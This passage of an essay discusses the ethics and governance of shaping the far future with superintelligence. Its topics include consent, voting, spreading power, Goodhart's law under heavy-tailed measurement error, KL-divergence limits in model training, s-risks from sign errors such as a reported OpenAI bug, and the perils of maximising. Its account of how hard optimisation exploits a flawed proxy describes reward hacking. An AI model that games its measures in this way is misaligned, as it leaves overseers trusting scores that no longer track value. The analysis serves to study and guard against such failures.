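No procedure can begin with everyone's consent, because somebody has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky holds that the programmers of a superintelligence deserve no more say than anybody else. He imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are building one and sincerely want to avoid a mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would give him the same advice, so he follows it himself. He admits that giving the decision to humanity is still the programmers' decision.

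Being fair to everyone in this way is different from having their permission. Yudkowsky says that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because humans predict each other badly and like to interfere. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine. But the machine might still overrule a woman who rejected its prediction of her values. He answers that her present decision counts for something, and that direct votes could take over once people are wise enough for their choices to match their volitions.

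Ordinary voting has a better claim to consent, but a majority could ban something that a minority values enormously. Votes can be used either to give people what they want or to pool their judgements about what is right. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a moral question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. On questions where most people share a blind spot, we may learn from a vote what people will accept but little about what is true.

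Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) suggest a way to make progress without agreeing on an ideal. They identify considerations that deserve more weight in policy on superintelligent AI than in other policy areas, and present them as directions in which to shift whatever political position someone already holds.

It is also unclear who belongs to "everyone". Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that even humanity as a whole may lack the standing to insist on its own norms, because we are probably not alone in the cosmos and far more powerful beings may already have norms of their own. He compares ignoring those norms to the arrogance of people who disregard social rules because they are sure they are right.

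MacAskill worries most that a few people will take the decision for themselves. He told Wiblin that the people who reach supreme power are often far worse than average, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. A dictator also has no equals to argue with, and so has less reason to reconsider anything.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would adopt the correct view and act on it. A single randomly chosen ruler has a 0.1% chance of being such a person. Among 1,000 rulers with equal power, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and among ten billion it is practically certain. The expected share of resources held by such people is 0.1% in every case. Spreading power helps by making it more likely that someone with the correct view can bargain, so it helps most if that view takes few resources to satisfy. If the correct view is linear and has to compete with other linear views, the stronger reason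 for spreading power is that real rulers are worse than randomly chosen ones.

Some people who worry about extinction would accept concentrated power temporarily, because fewer actors could then cause a disaster. Forethought has designed a project in which several countries, mostly democracies, would build superintelligence together. MacAskill thinks this would be safer than a project run by the United States alone. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about one in 3,000. The risks are not independent, but each country would also have a reason to stop the shared AI from helping another country's leader seize power. MacAskill doesn't present the project as ideal, and admits that shutting out competitors conflicts with his aim of spreading power.

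Forethought uses an example to argue against seeking power personally, even for someone who expects little agreement. Suppose that minds don't converge, that you have a billionth of all power, and that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. Spending your life increasing your power a hundredfold might raise this to about a millionth. Now suppose that minds do converge, and that the future will have 10% of its possible value if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would then achieve as much as a lifetime of seeking power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a dedicated person could do more than that.

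## Guarding against the harms of maximising

People who have agreed on a goal and on a fair way to pursue it can still do great harm by pursuing it too hard. They might fill galaxies with something that scores well on their measures of value without being valuable, or create suffering on an unprecedented scale. They might also come to believe that such a large goal justifies anything.

### When the measure stops tracking value

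In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A school that rewards teachers for test scores, for example, may get higher scores without more learning. Goodhart's law now covers any case in which selecting hard for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, breaks the connection between the two. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, including random error, which affects every imperfect measure.

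Suppose engineers use a valence meter to choose among 1,000 designs for a mind. Each design has a true value V and a measured value M = V + X, where X is the meter's error. V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone who knows only the sum has no reason to credit more of it to one part than to the other, so on average each accounts for half:

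E[V | M] = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = M/2.

The top score will be about 4.6 on average, which implies a true value of about 2.3. Choosing that design is still the right decision. But engineers who treated the score as the true value might give up something worth 3 to build it, and end up worse off.

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works through this case with medical trials and then varies the error. If the error's standard deviation is 3, its variance is 9 and only a tenth of any score is real. This matters for valence because a valence meter would be most accurate on minds like those used to calibrate it. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 1 for human-like minds and 3 for alien ones. Alien designs would take nearly all the top places because their scores vary more. Yet a human-like mind that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, compared with 1 for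 an alien mind that scores 10.

Engineers may not know how large the error is. If errors of 1 and 3 are equally common, a score of 2.5 implies an expected value of 0.64, but a score of 5 implies only 0.53, because the higher score makes the larger error more likely. In Neyman's last example, where the size of the error has no upper limit, a score of about 2.8 implies the highest expected value, and any higher score implies a lower one.

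That example has a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error both follow standard normal distributions, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. If both instead have probabilities proportional to e<sup>−√|x|</sup>, the uneven split is almost four times as likely. With heavy tails like these, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either value or error, and if error has the heavier tail, it is nearly always error.

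*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proves that if the error in a score is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, selecting for ever-higher scores eventually yields designs no better in expectation than one picked at random. Mild selection still helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error.

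More searching can therefore make things worse. Suppose a meter is badly wrong about one design in a billion, and gives each of those designs a higher score than any correct reading could reach. Engineers who test a thousand designs will almost certainly never find one, but engineers who test a trillion will find about a thousand, all ranked above every correctly scored design.

Ending up with an average design would be a catastrophe for a civilisation that had irreversibly filled its galaxies with it, though commenters on the proof objected that an average design is hardly catastrophic. The outcome can also be worse than average if error and value are related. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example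 of the strong form where the true value falls towards zero as the error grows without limit.

Even a more accurate meter can do harm. Suppose the meter measures excellent and terrible designs perfectly, but has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for ordinary ones. An excellent design can score 6 only if it is worth 6, as about one design in a billion is, whereas an ordinary design needs just a fairly lucky error. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to ordinary designs.

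Extreme scores may also come from situations where the measure no longer means anything. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. A meter based on the symmetry theory might similarly give a high score to a machine whose activity is perfectly consonant but which feels nothing. People can also manipulate a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. If a government gave resources to groups of minds according to their measured happiness, some groups would design minds to score highly on the meter.

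The best warning sign is a score that keeps rising while evidence that played no part in the selection stays flat. Engineers should therefore keep at least one test out of the selection process. Adding a second meter would also help. If the two meters have independent errors of the size in the first example, averaging them raises the share of a score that is real from a half to two thirds. But two meters calibrated on the same human reports would probably share their worst mistakes.

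Another safeguard is to stay close to designs that people already understand, but its effectiveness depends on how closeness is measured. Developers of language models often use KL divergence, which compares how likely each outcome is under a new policy and under the old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that limiting KL divergence isn't enough when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose scores above 100 million normally occur once in 10<sup>16</sup> tries, and a new policy produces them once in 10,000. These scores add at least 10,000 to the average, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that limiting a different measure, chi-squared divergence, can limit the damage. In this example, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million. However, a policy under this limit can do little that the old one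 would almost never have done, so the limit is useful mainly when the old policy was already good.

### How a good plan could produce suffering

A failed measure might only waste a galaxy, but a large project could also fill one with suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering that is significant compared with the future suffering we could expect to influence. A future can contain such a disaster and still be good overall. For example, an event that created 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings would count even if 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones already existed.

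Suffering can spread without anyone wanting it. Farmers don't raise animals to hurt them, yet the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to 70 billion in 2020. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* suggests that an indifferent civilisation in space might run its industry on digital workers that suffer, simulate evolution in enough detail to create sentient animals, or seed planets with wildlife. The danger is greatest when causing suffering saves money and the victims have no political power. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that an AI faithful to society's present values could make such neglect permanent. The obvious safeguard is to find out whether a kind of mind suffers before making a trillion copies of it, though that again requires a trustworthy measure.

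Conflict could cause suffering even if all the agents involved dislike suffering, because one side may carry out a threat that both then regret. The guide recommends research on how powerful AI systems could avoid such conflicts, as a more reliable way to reduce s-risks than general work on making AI follow human intentions. That general work could also give a sadistic ruler better control of a dangerous technology.

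A nearly correct objective can be more dangerous than a completely wrong one. A machine built only to maximise paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, but a single mistake could make a machine built to maximise happiness produce suffering instead. Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, gives the toy example of a machine with a perfect description of human values and a minus sign in front of it. In a less extreme case, a machine might try to create happy minds but get the design slightly wrong and fill the universe with minds that have depression or schizophrenia. Sign errors have already happened on a small scale. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce them.

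Suppose a civilisation plans to fill its galaxies with hedonium, but there is a probability ε that an error will produce dolorium instead. If a unit of pain matters k times as much as a unit of pleasure, the plan is better than leaving the galaxies empty only if

ε < 1/(1 + k).

If k is 1, the plan could tolerate an error rate of almost 50%. If k is 1,000, it could tolerate only about 0.1%.

Tomasik suggests that the risk of a near miss is close to zero if people don't try to give AI human values and zero if they succeed perfectly, so partial progress could increase it. He isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than indifferent machines.

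Several teams could write the objective independently and compare their versions, and engineers could build a small sample and examine it before expanding. The choice of objective also affects what would happen if the goal were reversed. A machine that counted only happiness would then minimise it, which an empty universe would achieve. But even if its goal were not reversed, the machine would do nothing about suffering that it caused by accident. A machine that counted only suffering would never fill space with badly designed "happy" minds, but reversing its goal would be disastrous, because it would then maximise suffering.

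### Whether expansion is worth the risk

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, leaving happiness aside. Pearce proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that there may be no such animals, that many people would object to interfering with them, and that spreading life is easier than rescuing it. Settlers could also use far more energy than wildlife does. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that ran minds on all of a star's light would therefore cause more suffering than the wildlife on an Earth-like planet, unless it caused less than a two-billionth as much per unit of light.

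If humans stayed at home, crueller aliens might settle the same galaxies. Tomasik gives alien settlement a value of −1 and humane human settlement a value of −0.5, then supposes a 50% chance that humans would lose control to something as bad as the aliens. Human settlement would then have an expected value of −0.75, making it better than staying at home only if the chance of aliens arriving was above 75%. MacAskill's rough guess for that chance was 50%. Tomasik acknowledges that different inputs could easily change the conclusion.

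These calculations leave out everything good about the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, conclude the opposite, partly because powerful people are more likely to want happiness than suffering. How much this helps depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. If the future contains 100 times as much happiness as suffering, someone who requires a ratio of 10 would judge it good, but someone who requires 1,000 would judge it bad. Some effective altruists have privately estimated that the future's ratio will be a million to one, which the Center on Long-Term Risk considers far too confident given how many sources of suffering nobody has thought of yet.

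Suffering-focused ethics covers several views that give priority to preventing suffering. Some weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, while others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony. Another, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Supporters point out that on the total view, any world of perfectly happy people is worse than some world in which huge numbers live in torment and far more have lives barely worth living. Giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid this, because enough additional lives can still outweigh it. Only the stricter views avoid it, and they have serious drawbacks of their own. On the strictest, one more life of agony can make a future worse even if trillions of people flourish in it.

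Supporters of survival reply that living people can still change course if they learn that expansion is a mistake. Tomasik doubts that they would, because most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would probably use it to run more minds. People also disagree about how likely the worst futures are, and nobody has good enough evidence to settle the matter. The *Beginner's guide* considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, whereas *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in probability and severity.

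Tomasik would accept space settlement in exchange for safeguards, such as a ban on simulations that contain suffering. He doesn't recommend trying to stop it, because the people who develop the technology will hold most of the power and will most want to expand. Opposing groups could also agree not to fund campaigns that cancel each other out, and instead spend the money on something they both support.

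### Leaving most of the cosmos alone

Another way to limit the damage is to use very little of what we could reach. C. S. Lewis hoped that humans would never leave Earth, because they would spread their wickedness. Others may agree with him for different reasons. A suffering-focused thinker may see empty space as harmless and any settlement as risking agony for others. An environmentalist may believe that untouched worlds are valuable in themselves, even if nobody ever sees them. The engineer Marshall Savage took the opposite view, writing in 1994 that refusing to bring life to the stars would be a terrible crime.

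Forethought contrasts this with the view that a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces, so a permanent reserve would waste most of the possible value. A reserve also wouldn't prevent every kind of suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses the term "natural s-risk" for the possibility that wild animals suffer on an astronomical scale without any powerful agent being involved. If such animals exist on other planets, leaving them alone would let their suffering continue.

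The strongest argument for restraint is that a civilisation that fills a galaxy with self-copying machines may never be able to undo it, while waiting loses little if there are no rivals. This argument doesn't depend on whether empty space is good. It supports a temporary reserve, but a permanent one would be another form of lock-in.

### Limits on what people may do for the goal

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) applies a similar worry to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which he considers a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists can't define or reliably measure the good, and some want more people in the far future while others want fewer. If they all maximised without restraint,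 he would expect bitter conflict, broken promises and a good deal of deception.

Karnofsky mostly agrees that lying and betrayal are counterproductive for a maximiser, but doubts that this argument would persuade everyone. If even 20% of the movement decided that dishonesty would help, the others would have less reason to stay honest, and everybody's reputation would suffer. Spreading a good goal can therefore do harm. He also thinks honesty is good in itself, and would distrust an argument against it even if he couldn't find the mistake.

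Karnofsky thought most effective altruists avoided these problems because they were reasonable people with many values. One commenter argued that the ordinary wish to fit in pushes them towards too much moderation, if anything. Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, a prominent effective altruist, was later convicted of fraud. Karnofsky said after the collapse that he would have written the reassuring part of his essay differently.

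Rights offer firmer protection. Nozick treated them as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goods to maximise. Someone who wanted to minimise murders might commit one to prevent five, but a side constraint against murder forbids it. A weaker protection, which large enough benefits could override, would do little at cosmic scale. Newberry estimates that the reachable universe could support 10<sup>44</sup> digital lives per century. Raising the chance of such a century by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would add 10,000 expected lives, so a strict maximiser would kill an innocent person to achieve it.

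Utilitarians usually answer that nobody could know such a thing, and that people do more good by keeping firm rules than by calculating each case. Suppose breaking a serious moral rule would be for the best in one case out of 1,000, and someone judges these cases correctly 95% of the time. Across 1,000 cases, that person would approve about 51 violations, of which only about one would be justified. Goodhart's law strengthens the point, since if a plan looks good enough to justify murder, the planner has probably overestimated its benefits.

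This defence is convincing for humans, but it makes rights depend on human fallibility. A planner who made only one mistake in 100,000 would be right about nearly all the violations it approved, and the utilitarian would have to let it proceed. Someone who believes in side constraints would still think those violations wrong. But absolute constraints are hard to apply to risk, because almost any large project might kill someone. Many philosophers therefore let a constraint give way when enough is at stake. If they set the threshold at a million lives, any sufficiently ambitious plan for the galaxies will exceed it. A constraint can survive at this scale only if speculative future lives don't count towards the threshold, or if there is no threshold for acts such as deliberate murder.

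People who make exceptions for themselves or keep their reasoning secret are the ones to watch. *Managing risks while trying to do good* warns that people often win admiration for trying to do good before anyone has seen the results. Outside critics with the power to stop a project would help, as would withholding praise until the results are in.

### A checklist for proposals

Anyone judging a plan to optimise the universe could ask five questions:

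1. What exactly is it trying to increase, and which serious moral views would consider the result worthless or terrible?
2. Has anyone tested the measure of success on the designs that score highest, using evidence that played no part in choosing them?
3. Which steps could later generations undo, and what would they lose by waiting before the first step they couldn't?
4. What would the plan produce if its objective had one part missing or the wrong sign, and how likely is that?
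5. Who has agreed to it, who could still refuse, and who speaks for the minds it would create?
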